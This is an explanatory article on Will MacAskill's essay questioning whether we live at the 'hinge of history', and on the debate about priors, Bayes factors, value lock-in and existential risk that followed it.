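# Will MacAskill's "Are We Living at the Most Influential Time in History?" and the debate over it

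## What the post claims and what it means by "most influential"

The philosopher Will MacAskill posted the essay *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 September 2019. MacAskill, who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, helped to found effective altruism, a movement he describes as using evidence and reason to help others as much as possible. The Forum is the movement's online discussion board, where people post work in progress and others criticize it. MacAskill argued that we are probably not living at the most influential time in history, and that people who care about the far future should therefore seriously consider saving resources for later. Toby Ord, Carl Shulman and many others replied at length.

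The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote "We live during the hinge of history". He argued that science and technology had never changed the world so fast, and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if we act wisely for a few centuries. He went further in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, arguing that there are probably no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, so only we could start a galaxy-wide civilisation that lasts for billions of years, and we could also prevent it.

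Parfit never argued for the claim in print, as MacAskill notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the revised version of the post. In the talk, Parfit did give one short argument, that a large asteroid could wipe us out while we all live on one planet. The revision came out as a working paper in September 2020 and as a chapter of *Ethics and Existence*, an Oxford University Press volume on Parfit's legacy, in 2022. Kelsey Piper (2019) discussed the post for Vox within a month of its appearance, in *Is this the most important century in human history?*, and the EA Forum's *Hinge of history* page lists a September 2020 BBC Future article by Richard Fisher.

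MacAskill began with the fact, which he found odd, that many people around him accepted both strong longtermism and the hinge of history hypothesis. Strong longtermism is the view that the value of our actions depends mainly on their effects on the very long-run future. The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that we are living at the most influential time ever. Taking "time" to mean a century, he guessed that many longtermists he knew would give the hypothesis a probability above 30%. In a footnote, he put his own probability between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable". The chapter gives no equivalent figure, and *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a later Forum post, criticises the omission.

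Someone might hold the two views together because they think that most value lies in the far future but that people at most times could do nothing about it, so longtermism can guide action only if we happen to live at an exceptional time. MacAskill rejects this reasoning. With stakes so large, even a 0.1% chance of living at the most influential time might justify working on extinction risk over helping people today. Longtermism could also guide action in a century that is fairly influential but not the most influential, provided some actions have lasting effects that are good in expectation. And a longtermist who found nothing useful to do now could still pass resources on to someone later. He called the resulting position "outside-view longtermism". Someone who holds it keeps the concern for the far future and expects the present to be roughly as ordinary as past trends suggest.

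### The definition

To compare two times, say 1650 and 1950, MacAskill asks whether you would rather give one extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living at the first or the second. The altruist you choose lives at the more "influential" time (he also says "hingey"). The recipient must spend the resources on direct work, such as reducing extinction risk, rather than invest them. MacAskill provisionally sets the unit at a megajoule of stored energy, which can take the form of grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

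This measure is per unit of resources, so an era can settle a great deal about the future and still score low. MacAskill says the 20th century may have been a bigger deal than the 17th, but the 17th had about a fifth as many people, so a single altruist might have had more direct impact then. Suppose, for illustration, that the 20th century settled three times as much about the future as the 17th. If we divide each century's influence equally among the people alive, a person in the 20th century has three fifths as much as a person in the 17th.

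The definition also combines how pivotal a time is, meaning how much is being decided, with how much people at the time know about affecting the outcome. Hunter-gatherers could have done more to speed up technology than anyone can now, but they could not have known that this would benefit the distant future, so on MacAskill's measure they had little influence. For the same reason, he doubts that an altruist in 1600 could have done much good directly, regardless of the population figures. Our own time could therefore be extraordinarily pivotal and still not be the most influential, if we understand too little to make good use of it.

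MacAskill's chapter defines influence more precisely, as the good someone could do in expectation, whether or not they do it. A person who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, counts as highly influential even if they kept quiet. The chapter also uses our own expectations, even when we judge people who will know more than we do. Suppose we think we have a 60% chance of spending a unit of resources well, which would have a value of 1, and that some future person has an 80% chance. Passing the unit on then gains 0.2 in expectation, so we should accept losses of up to 0.2 to pass it on.

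The chapter also switches from times to people, because a farmer in a poor country may have no access to the opportunities that make a time influential. The hypothesis becomes that we are among the very most influential people out of the astronomical number who will ever live. One way to make this precise would be to say that we are among the million most influential.

The definition fits the decision MacAskill cares about, whether to spend now or pass resources on, but it is awkward for comparisons with the past. Shulman pointed out in the comments that there was no community of longtermists in earlier centuries, so their actual returns were zero. To estimate what the returns would have been, we have to imagine a longtermist living then, and the answer depends on how much modern thinking we give that person. MacAskill agreed that this was tricky and allowed that he might be combining too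 much in one concept.

Another commenter objected that reducing extinction risk is also a way of leaving decisions to later people, which blurs the line between direct work and passing resources on. MacAskill conceded to a different commenter that the line was less clear than he would like. He also said he should drop the Axial Age, when several of today's major religions took shape, from his list of influential periods, because spreading a religion looks more like building a movement than doing direct work.

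Shulman also wanted a more elegant word than "hingeyness". MacAskill then ran a straw poll on the Forum, and "pivotality" came first with 26% of 65 votes, though it describes only half of the concept. The chapter uses "influentialness" because MacAskill worried that "hingeyness" sounded unserious.

### Two views that would make the hypothesis true

On the Time of Perils view, extinction risk is unusually high now and will fall to a very low level if we survive. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations acquiring the power to destroy themselves before they had the wisdom to control it. On this view, the dangerous period began with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens may make it worse.

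High risk alone does not establish the hinge of history hypothesis. If risk will be higher still in some later century, that century may be more influential. If risk stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect, and MacAskill thought the case for strong longtermism would then fail. A commenter showed that this last conclusion does not follow. Suppose the risk is 2% per century indefinitely and we can permanently cut it to 1%. Humanity's expected survival then rises from 50 centuries to 100, which adds 500 billion lives at ten billion people per century. MacAskill accepted the point, saying he had been thinking of cuts in a single period. He doubted that anyone could lower the risk for all future centuries, except perhaps by changing society's values just before they became fixed, and that argument would rest on the second view below.

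People now must also be able to do unusually much about the risk, perhaps because so few are trying. If the danger were great but nobody could reduce it, the Time of Perils view would be of historical interest but wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. One commenter imagined the reverse case, in which the main threats were asteroids and supervolcanoes. Nobody could do anything about them before the 20th century, and space colonies might make them survivable after the 21st. The years in between would then be critical even if the risk during them were low.

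The other route is the Value Lock-in view, on which a coming technology will let those who control it fix the values that govern the future. In the version MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone builds an artificial intelligence as capable as a human, probably this century, and it quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. Its goals, or those of whoever controls it, then determine everything. Shulman suggested to MacAskill a more general version that covers any technique, genetic or otherwise, for engineering the next generation's motives.

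The hypothesis follows more easily from lock-in, because nobody living after lock-in has anything comparable left to decide. But someone who argues this way still has to show that lock-in is close and that altruists alive today can affect how it turns out. If lock-in were three centuries away, some later generation would be the most influential, though earlier people might still matter a lot by preventing extinction or shaping the values that get locked in.

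Accepting either view means giving the hypothesis a high probability. Parfit's position, as MacAskill reconstructs it, is that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, we are among the most influential people who will ever live. Anyone who accepts this and doesn't think self-destruction extremely likely should give the hypothesis a probability of more than 10%.

### Weaker claims

Several critics thought the hypothesis was stronger than longtermists need. The mildest alternative is to say that our time is enormously influential, even if another is more so, and that the difference matters very little in practice. MacAskill anticipated this in the post. He replied that, before considering the evidence, we are ten times as likely to be in one of the ten most influential centuries as in the single most influential one, but that this is still extremely unlikely. He added that the weaker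 claim does not fit the Bostrom–Yudkowsky story, which makes the arrival of superintelligence the decisive moment for the whole future. And if a more influential time lies ahead, the obvious response is to send resources to it.

The point about Bostrom and Yudkowsky is weaker than it looks. *Some initial thoughts* suggests softening their view so that the lock-in ends after a period that is moderate on cosmic scales. A century could then matter enormously without deciding everything, which some people may find more plausible. The point about sending resources ahead seems stronger to readers in either camp, but it depends on the resources arriving.

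Greg Lewis raised this in the comments. He argued that when deciding what to do, we should compare our time with the times we can pass resources on to, which might be the next thousand years or so, rather than with the distant past or a million years from now. MacAskill called the point "well-taken", credited Lewis in a footnote, and formulated a restricted hypothesis that we are among the very most influential of the people who will live over the coming 1,000 years.

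He still thinks the restricted version is unlikely. His best reason is that the features that make our time look special, such as living early in history, on one planet and amid fast growth, will probably last for a few centuries, so they are about as much evidence for 2200 as for today. He also warns against treating 1,000 years as a firm limit, since even a small chance of preserving a growing fund for longer could be worth a lot. But the restriction greatly weakens the claim that living at the right moment would be an astonishing coincidence. According to *Some initial thoughts*, if there is one 20-year window in the next 1,000 years when longtermists should spend, the chance that we are in it is 1 in 50 before looking at any evidence.

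A third group of commenters left the past out of the comparison. William Kiely took the question to be whether this century is more influential than every later one. Another commenter suggested that influence might always have been falling, for instance because populations grow. Prehistory would then have been more influential than today, and today would be more influential only than later times.

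MacAskill had granted part of this in the post, where he said that we can try to save for future times but can't send anything back. He still considered the past because it is evidence about the trend. If influence has fallen steadily, now is probably more influential than later, and if it has risen or fluctuated, some later time may well be more influential than ours. Leaving out the past barely changes his starting odds, because nearly all the centuries he counts lie ahead. But it does change which arguments could succeed, since a steady decline would make this the most influential century remaining even if our time were not special in any other way.

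MacAskill still takes seriously the idea that we live at the most influential time. His estimate of 0.1% to 1% is at least a hundred times the starting probability he proposed, and the chapter says there are strong arguments that this century "might be unusually influential". He also thinks that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years. He wrote in the post that even someone with only 0.1% credence in the hypothesis might plausibly put significant resources into whatever would be best if it were true. In the comments he said more directly that longtermists should follow a mixed strategy, with a significant share of their effort going to near-term work and a significant share to the long term.

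*Correction to the text above: under "Weaker claims", the sentence beginning "The point about sending resources ahead" contains a slip. It should read: "The point about sending resources ahead is stronger, but it depends on the resources arriving."*

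## How low the starting probability should be

MacAskill's argument starts from a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped found effective altruism and later wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, told him in the comments that the argument depended mostly on this prior. Ord agreed that if MacAskill's figure was right, the evidence probably couldn't overcome it. This surprised MacAskill, who had thought he and his critics disagreed mainly about the Time of Perils and Value Lock-in views themselves.

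In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill derived his starting probability from a guess about how long civilisation might last. Stars will stop forming naturally in roughly a trillion years, or ten billion centuries, and he gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of surviving until then. Multiplying the two gives an expected future of at least a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential (a "uniform prior"), ours has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. MacAskill thought this too low in one respect, because people in the final centuries have hardly any future left to influence. Spreading the probability over only the first tenth of the span, 100,000 centuries, raises the chance to 1 in 100,000. He called the argument very rough and asked for more discussion of it.

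### Averaging over possible lifespans

William Kiely showed in the comments that the arithmetic was wrong. The million centuries is an average over futures of very different lengths, but MacAskill had treated it as civilisation's exact lifespan. His assumptions allow for as many as ten billion centuries. If each of those has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being the most influential, the chances total 10,000, when they should total 1.

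Kiely's own method takes each possible lifespan of civilisation separately and compares our century only with later ones. If civilisation ends this century, ours is the most influential century remaining, because it is the only one. If it ends next century, ours has one chance in two, and if it ends in the century after that, one in three. Kiely then multiplies each chance by the probability of that lifespan and adds up the results.

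Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% in every century. The prior is then 1% + 0.99%/2 + 0.98%/3 and so on, which comes to about 4.65%. The expected lifespan is about 100 centuries, so MacAskill's method would give 1%. Now suppose the risk is 10% this century, then zero until the 1,000th century, when extinction is certain. The prior is 10% × 1 plus 90% × 1/1,000, or 10.09%. MacAskill's method gives about 0.11%, or 1.1% if only the first tenth of the span counts. Kiely thought 0.11% and 1.1% were both plainly too low, because there is a 10% chance that no later century will exist to be more influential than ours.

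The corrected method gives no definite answer under MacAskill's original assumptions. The 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years adds very little to the sum, so the answer depends almost entirely on how we spread the other 99.99% over shorter futures, which he hadn't specified.

MacAskill conceded the error ("I think I messed up this bit") but kept the low prior. Correct averaging raises the prior mostly by counting cases in which we are the most influential people in a small population, and he thought these mattered much less than cases in which the population is vast. He argued that a longtermist should assume a vast population and apply the uniform prior to it. This has some merit because, as another commenter pointed out, a short future in which nobody can do much makes it more likely that our century ranks first but adds little to the expected value of acting now.

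Kiely answered that a population may be small only because people failed to make it large. Perhaps we will soon face a single obstacle, such as handing over control to a benevolent AI, and life will flourish for billions of years if we succeed and end if we fail. If people saved their money and then went extinct, the total population would be small, but they could have prevented that. MacAskill's definition seems to favour Kiely, since a generation that could have saved the future but didn't should still count as influential.

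### Self-sampling and the vast future

In March 2020 MacAskill added a correction to the post. If civilisation lasts for n centuries, the prior probability that our century is the most influential is 1/n. The overall prior depends on how likely each value of n is, but he proposed to discuss only the joint claim that we live at the most influential time and have an enormous future.

He based the 1/n on the Self-Sampling Assumption, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the principle that we should reason as if we were a random member of all the observers in our world. For example, before you learn anything about yourself, your probability of being one of the 1,000 strongest people in the UK should be 1,000 in 66.4 million. Philosophers dispute whether to add a second principle, the self-indication assumption, which gives more probability to worlds with more observers. MacAskill accepts it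 but doesn't need it here, since he fixes the number of people before asking which of them we are.

In the chapter, MacAskill applies the principle to people instead of centuries. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, so even with only a billion people per century, there would be 10,000 trillion people. If people settled 0.1% of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, with the same population at each, there would be a trillion trillion. The prior that we are among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion, about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior is one in a hundred million. He says the precise numbers don't matter as long as they are astronomical.

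Mogensen (2022), a colleague of MacAskill's at the Global Priorities Institute, replies in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that this changes the subject. If the hypothesis includes a vast future population, it entails that we survive, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. For Parfit, the hinge of history was a time when our survival was in doubt, which made reducing the risk of extinction especially urgent.

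The obvious repair is to require only that the *expected* future population be astronomical, which someone who fears early extinction can accept. But then the very low prior no longer follows. Let N be the number of people still to come, in millions. For any particular value n, the Self-Sampling Assumption gives us a 1/n chance of being among the million most influential. Weighting by the probability of each value gives

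Pr(we are among the top million) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N),

where E stands for the expected value. The original post had in effect used 1/E(N). The two differ enormously when short futures and vast futures both have a fair chance, because the short ones dominate E(1/N) and the vast ones dominate E(N). This is Kiely's point in general form, and Mogensen credits him with a similar one in a footnote.

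Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. E(1/N) is then at least 10% × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. It is also far below the 10% that Kiely got from the same chance of extinction, because Kiely was counting centuries rather than people. If ours is the last century, it is the most influential one left, but even in the last generation only one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential. So correct averaging doesn't by itself produce a high prior when the claim is about people. However, someone deciding how to spend money on the far future isn't a typical person, and MacAskill granted in the comments that the small number of people trying to influence that future is a reason to raise the estimate above the prior.

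MacAskill could try to restore a low figure by including people who have already died. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential people ever is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen argues that this doesn't help, because the choice between spending and saving depends on how our influence compares with that of people who will live later, and because MacAskill himself believes that the present is more influential than any earlier time.

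None of this raises the conditional prior, which is the probability that we are among the most influential people given that trillions of trillions will follow us. In Kiely's second example, 10 of the 10.09 percentage points come from the case in which we die out this century. MacAskill's reconstruction of Parfit requires the conditional probability to be high, so the low figure is still a problem for someone who expects us to survive and expects our descendants to see this century as decisive. But it gives no reason to think that extinction this century is unlikely, or that we can't prevent it.

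### Ord's declining prior

Kiely and Mogensen keep the uniform prior within a future of any given length, but Ord objected to the uniform prior itself. He argued that when a range extends indefinitely in one direction, the prior should decline in that direction. MacAskill had instead picked a somewhat arbitrary end point and spread the probability evenly up to it.

Ord also gave a reason specific to this case, which Carl Shulman raised too. An early extinction or lock-in rules out any later one. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening in any century, provided it hasn't happened already, the chance that it first happens in the tenth century from now is about 0.9%, and the chance that it first happens in the thousandth is less than one in two million.

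We don't know the chance per century, so Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each century without the event makes the high rates less plausible, and after n such centuries the chance of the event in the next one is 1/(n+2). *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries, which gives roughly 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1. It gives 1/(2n+2), or about 1 in 4,000, which makes his case slightly harder.

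Ord then proposed measuring history by lives instead of years. A century is a two-thousandth of our species' time so far, but about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Measured by lives, the chance of a first pivotal event in the coming century is about 5% by Laplace's rule and 2.5% by the Jeffreys prior. He thought the available evidence could easily raise either figure above 10%.

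MacAskill agreed that people were a better unit than centuries, but he also changed the claim from living at the most influential time to being among the most influential people. With a uniform prior over the first 100 billion people, your chance of being among the 100,000 most influential is 1 in a million. That is as low as his original starting probability, whereas counting people had raised Ord's a hundredfold.

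### Whether Laplace's rule fits the question

MacAskill's first complaint was that the rule fails for similar claims. Under it, the first person ever to live would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. The result also depends on when we start counting. The chance is more than 1 in 5 if we start from the industrial revolution, less than three centuries ago, but less than one in a million if we start from the first mammals. A uniform prior also changes with the group we choose, but MacAskill thought it did so without contradiction. For example, you can have a 1 in 5 million chance of being the funniest person in Scotland and a 1 in 7.5 billion chance of being the funniest in the world.

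His third example is a world that will contain exactly three people. By Laplace's rule, the first has a 1/2 chance of being the most influential. The second can be the most influential only if the first isn't, so that chance is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. For the third it is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. These chances add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1, because one of the three must be the most influential.

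If the rule is about an event that may never happen, the missing quarter is the chance that three people live and die without a lock-in. MacAskill had noticed that he and Ord were assigning priors to different propositions. Ord's was "there is a lock-in or extinction event this century", and MacAskill's was "I am at the most influential time ever". Another commenter illustrated the difference by saying that we might expect the first year with someone called Steve to come early in history, but the year with the most Steves could come much later.

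Ord accepted much of this. He said he would use Laplace's rule only where the eventual population is radically uncertain or where an event happening once prevents it from happening later, not for arbitrary superlatives in a population of known size. He thought influence was such a case. If humanity were going to end next century, he argued, nobody should be surprised to learn that this century or the next was the most influential. He also replied that counting by people removes most of the problem with the start date, because so few people lived in the early period.

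MacAskill was less confident about one further worry. The rule gives the same probability to a lock-in of Kantian values, fascist values or any other values, and adding enough of these probabilities together makes some lock-in this century almost certain. Ord agreed that this was a problem. He suggested first estimating how long each event would take to have an even chance of happening, and then using the rule only to adjust for the time that has passed without it.

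He also thought MacAskill's method led to conclusions that its assumptions did not support. If a century containing extinction or permanent lock-in has a decent chance of being the most influential, then a tiny prior on our being at the most influential time implies that neither event is at all likely in the next century. Yet MacAskill based that prior on an assumed lifespan for civilisation that was compatible with a 50% chance of extinction next century. This objection is strong against the original post but largely does not apply to the March 2020 version, because a prior for the joint claim does not limit the probability of futures that end early. It still implies that a lock-in this century followed by trillions of people is almost impossible, unless people who live before a lock-in have little influence over it.

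Ord was asked how likely it was, on his own prior, that the most influential century had already happened. He answered "Quite high", and admitted that this was a problem for his prior but not for MacAskill's. By Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event was only 1 in 2,001. Ord thought this counted against the prior but didn't quite rule it out.

The admission also weakens Ord's argument from uncertainty about which prior is right. He had argued that anyone who gave his prior serious weight alongside MacAskill's would end up with a substantial starting probability. A one in ten chance that Ord's 5% is right makes the starting probability about 0.5%. But a commenter asked whether 2,000 centuries without an event should count heavily against Ord's prior. If his prior begins with a one in ten chance of being right, and the alternative prior made the lack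 of an event almost certain, those centuries reduce that chance to about one in 18,000. Ord replied that this might be the better way to combine the priors, and that it would lessen or remove his prior's effect on the starting probability.

Ord kept a more modest claim, which he had said was his main one. He argued that the prior should decline over time, whatever the formula, and that MacAskill therefore can't rule out the hypothesis from the prior alone. He added that a declining prior doesn't establish his own high figure either. MacAskill had said in the thread that he was sympathetic to giving earlier people more weight, though he thought Ord's version too extreme. One commenter averaged over several simple patterns in which influence rises, falls or stays level. Assuming a big future, and allowing for the fact that earlier people can affect later ones, this person put about 2% on the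 most influential moment falling in the next ten centuries and more than 50% on its being in the past.

By the time of the chapter, MacAskill regarded Ord's proposal as "a red herring". He accepts that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but he treats the reasons for this as evidence rather than as part of the prior. In the thread, he had said he would understand if someone counted them as part of the prior. The difference is partly one of classification, since an argument that our early position matters should lead to the same final probability either way. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* nevertheless faults the chapter for not discussing the choice of prior in detail, and favours being uncertain about which one to use.

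The choice matters less if we consider only the next 1,000 years or so, which is as far ahead as we might realistically pass resources. A uniform prior over the next ten centuries gives ours a 10% chance of being the most influential of them, which is higher than either of Ord's priors for a pivotal event this century. But if we count people instead of centuries, and a hundred billion people will live in that time, the prior of being among the million most influential is still 1 in 100,000.

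## Whether the evidence can overcome a low prior

A very low prior isn't decisive by itself, because evidence often overcomes one. Any particular ordering of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, but anyone who sees the cards dealt face up should be confident of their order. MacAskill used this example in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* to show that improbability alone wasn't enough for his case, and he argued that the hinge of history hypothesis is also "fishy".

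### Why the hypothesis looks fishy

Suppose the cards come out in perfect order instead, clubs from two to ace, then diamonds, and so on. A fair shuffle is just as likely to produce this sequence as any other, but it could also be that nobody shuffled the pack. If you had put the chance of that at one in a million, and an unshuffled pack is certain to come out in order, it is now about 10^62 times as likely that the pack wasn't shuffled as that it was shuffled fairly. A jumbled sequence gives no such reason to doubt the shuffle, because a failure to shuffle wouldn't make that particular sequence likely.

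MacAskill thinks that seeming to live at the most influential time is like seeing the ordered pack, and that bad reasoning is the rival explanation. He says he would have no similar reason for suspicion if he had concluded that he lived in the 1,047th most influential century.

MacAskill suspects three biases. The first is salience. We can see what is happening around us, but we know nothing about many future technologies and institutions, and we take past events for granted. In the chapter, he gives the example of Li Si, a philosopher of China's Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival lords because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages". The second is confirmation bias. People who want the world to do more about extinction risk, including MacAskill, would be glad if others thought the risk was high, even if it is low, so they may overstate it without meaning to. The third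 is that people have a poor record of judging how much new developments matter, and MacAskill thinks they often exaggerate the dangers of technology. He mentions trains, bicycles and genetically modified crops, but admits that these are anecdotes and would like someone to study the question properly.

A commenter pointed out that people have also made the opposite mistake. Lucretius in ancient Rome, and Isaac Newton about 1,800 years later, both noticed how many inventions were recent and took this as a sign that the world or humanity was young, rather than that their own era was unusually innovative. MacAskill replied that such errors don't justify a high probability that our time is the most influential, and that if every generation is more influential than the last, we should save for later ones.

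### How strong the evidence would have to be

The Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | not hypothesis)

A footnote in MacAskill's chapter mistakenly gives the posterior odds, P(hypothesis | evidence) / P(not hypothesis | evidence), but his calculations use the correct ratio.

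To raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, the evidence must raise the odds from 1:99,999 to 1:9. That requires a Bayes factor of about 11,000, which MacAskill rounds to 10,000. The chapter's prior of 1 in 100 million requires a factor of about 10 million. He says that a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 gives a factor of around 3, under certain assumptions, and that a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The case for the Time of Perils and Value Lock-in views consists of informal arguments, mostly not based on data, extrapolated trends or well-understood mechanisms. MacAskill couldn't see why these should count for much more than one good trial, let alone thousands of times more.

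The comparison with a trial makes large factors sound rarer than they are, since looking at a dealt pack of cards provides an enormous one. MacAskill accepts that evidence could in principle be strong enough. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Robert Wiblin worried that someone with so low a prior would dismiss even an imminent nuclear war as a hallucination. MacAskill answered that a president about to program the first human-level AI would have extremely strong evidence, but that we don't.

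His other calculation puts numbers on the fishiness argument and doesn't depend on the comparison with trials. Suppose people at the hinge would certainly have apparent evidence of it, and people at other times would have a 1% chance of having such evidence. The Bayes factor is then 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000.

The 1% false-alarm rate assumes that only one of the past 100 centuries would have looked like the hinge to the people living in it. MacAskill thought this conservative, given the births of the major religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars. One commenter doubted that false alarms were so common, because most people before about 1500 probably saw the world as stagnant or cyclical. But raising the probability that we live at the hinge to 1 in 10 would take a false-alarm rate of about one century in 11,000, which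 no historical record could establish because our species has existed for only about 2,000 centuries.

However, the calculation gives equal weight to everything that makes a time seem momentous. The Reformation was an upheaval, but nobody then had nuclear weapons or lived in an economy growing by several per cent a year. Evidence specific to our time could have a much larger Bayes factor than the bare fact that our time seems important.

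Greg Lewis argued that if the prior is as low as MacAskill claims and the evidence is always weak, even people who do live at the hinge of history shouldn't believe that they do. Lewis suggested that if the prior for a given decade is one in a million and the evidence raises it to 1%, that may be the strongest signal anyone gets for a thousand years, and perhaps we should drop everything to act on it. MacAskill replied that he could imagine evidence that would make him highly confident. He also found it hard to imagine giving 1% to this decade while being sure that the figure would be much lower in each of the next 99 decades.

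### Fast growth and a single planet

MacAskill regards rapid growth as the strongest evidence that our time is unusually influential. The world economy grows by around 3.5% a year. If it grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth like ours can't last. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years or so around the present. MacAskill accepts this, and adds that a society that invents things quickly is more likely to invent a technology that decides its future. Spreading that 10% evenly over 100 centuries gives our century a 0.1% chance, which is a hundred times the post's prior and the bottom of MacAskill's range of 0.1% to 1%.

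One commenter, whom Wiblin identifies as the AI researcher Paul Christiano, thought growth deserved more weight than this. He estimated that output has grown by seven or eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over human history, and that the growth rate has risen by three or four. If the rate rose by one more, output could grow by nine orders of magnitude in a single century, more than in all of history so far.

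Christiano also considered the model he thought most conservative about future growth, in which growth is stable except for an agricultural and an industrial revolution. Each revolution made growth more than ten times as fast, and output grew only about a hundredfold between them. Output should grow another tenfold within the next century, so he put the chance of a third revolution in that time at "certainly >10%". Some would expect little change in a century because a century is short compared with history. He objected to calling this the "outside view", since such reasoning has failed badly in periods long enough for a lot of growth.

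In the interview, MacAskill put the chance of another such acceleration this century at "something like 10%", so the two men hardly disagreed about the number. But he questioned the method, because a change in climate may have set off the agricultural revolution, and culture and institutions may have set off the industrial one. If so, we can learn little from the amount of past growth about when the next revolution will come. He had also heard that the data on ancient populations are very poor.

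MacAskill's main objection was that inferring influence from fast growth is "quite a big leap". Someone living when farming began wouldn't have known how to improve the distant future. Rapid change can also ruin long-term plans. In his example, choosing the worse of the VHS and Betamax video formats matters little if DVDs replace both within a few years, but it could matter for thousands of years in a stagnant society.

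He also thinks that living on a single planet should raise our estimate a lot. One disaster could reach everybody, a given amount of resources is a large share of the world's total, and people can communicate almost instantly. In an interstellar civilisation, a message to even the nearest star would take over four years. But he doubts that spreading out would remove much of the risk. The chance that an asteroid large enough to matter hits Earth is only about one in a hundred million per year, and a hostile superintelligence could probably follow us to other planets. We may also stay mainly on Earth for tens of thousands of years, in which case many later centuries will share these conditions.

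### What follows from being early

Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, reached a similar figure in a different way. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he asked how strong the case for powerful AI this century had to be before people should take it seriously. He thought it 15–30% likely that ours is the most important century, in one sense or another. He put the chance that AI able to automate scientific research would be developed this century at about two thirds. If that happens, he thought there was at least an even chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, and if so, at least an even chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying these gives about a third for the first two steps and a sixth for all three.

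Karnofsky said the low prior had been close to his biggest reason for hesitation. But he thought it reasonable to expect people to launch a galaxy-wide civilisation within 100,000 years, or to give them a 10% chance of doing so within 10,000. Either way, a given century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for the launch. He called the gap between that prior and his own estimate of 15–30% about a hundredfold, though it is actually 150- to 300-fold. Specific arguments about AI are still needed to close the gap, but it is far smaller than the 10-million-fold gap in MacAskill's chapter.

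An Open Philanthropy report estimated the chance of human-level AI by 2100 using only how long people had been trying to build AI and how much effort they had put in, much as Laplace's rule uses only how long an event has failed to happen. Its best guess was 20%, with a range of about 5% to 35%. Another report, relevant to MacAskill's worry about track records, found that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

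In an email that Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky wrote that such work was basically about rebutting "the idea that there's a giant burden of proof". This is a fairly convincing reply to the low prior, but Karnofsky's estimate concerns how much is decided this century, while MacAskill's hypothesis also requires that an extra unit of resources do more good now than at any other time.

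The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, agreed that if MacAskill's prior is right, the hypothesis is suspicious and the arguments for it are too weak. But he thought it was suspicious because it places us early in history, not because it says early people are influential. If humanity has a vast future and about a tenth of everyone born so far is alive now, living in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. Someone who demands extraordinary evidence that we live in the most influential century should therefore demand almost as much evidence that we are this early.

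MacAskill said in the interview that it makes little difference whether the prior is one in a million or one in a trillion, because learning that we are early produces a correspondingly large update. If early times are much more likely to be influential, the undisputed fact that we are early provides most of his Bayes factor of 10 million, and the informal arguments have to provide only the rest.

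Shlegeris thought it plausible that early times are more influential. A small early population is easy to wipe out, while colonies spread across space will eventually be too far apart for one disaster to destroy them all. Technology may also create the means of extinction before it provides lasting protection. A commenter replied that there are good reasons to expect later times to be influential too, such as growing knowledge, and that it wasn't clear which reasons were stronger.

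Shlegeris added that the outside view also counts against saving. If investments compound over very long periods, the earliest investors can do far more good than almost anyone after them, which would make us exceptional again. MacAskill therefore can't treat every claim that we are exceptional as fishy. This doesn't contradict his hypothesis, because his definition of influence excludes investment, and he accepts that compounding favours earlier generations.

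### The simulation argument

Someone who finds our earliness too surprising to accept could conclude that the future will be short, or that we aren't really early because we live in a simulation. MacAskill's post included an argument of the second kind. Our descendants would probably study the most influential period more than any other, so they would simulate it more often. If we seem to live in that period, we are more likely to be in a simulation, where reducing extinction risk probably achieves much less. MacAskill concluded that we shouldn't become much more confident that we are both living at the most influential time and outside a simulation, though he was reluctant to rely on this argument.

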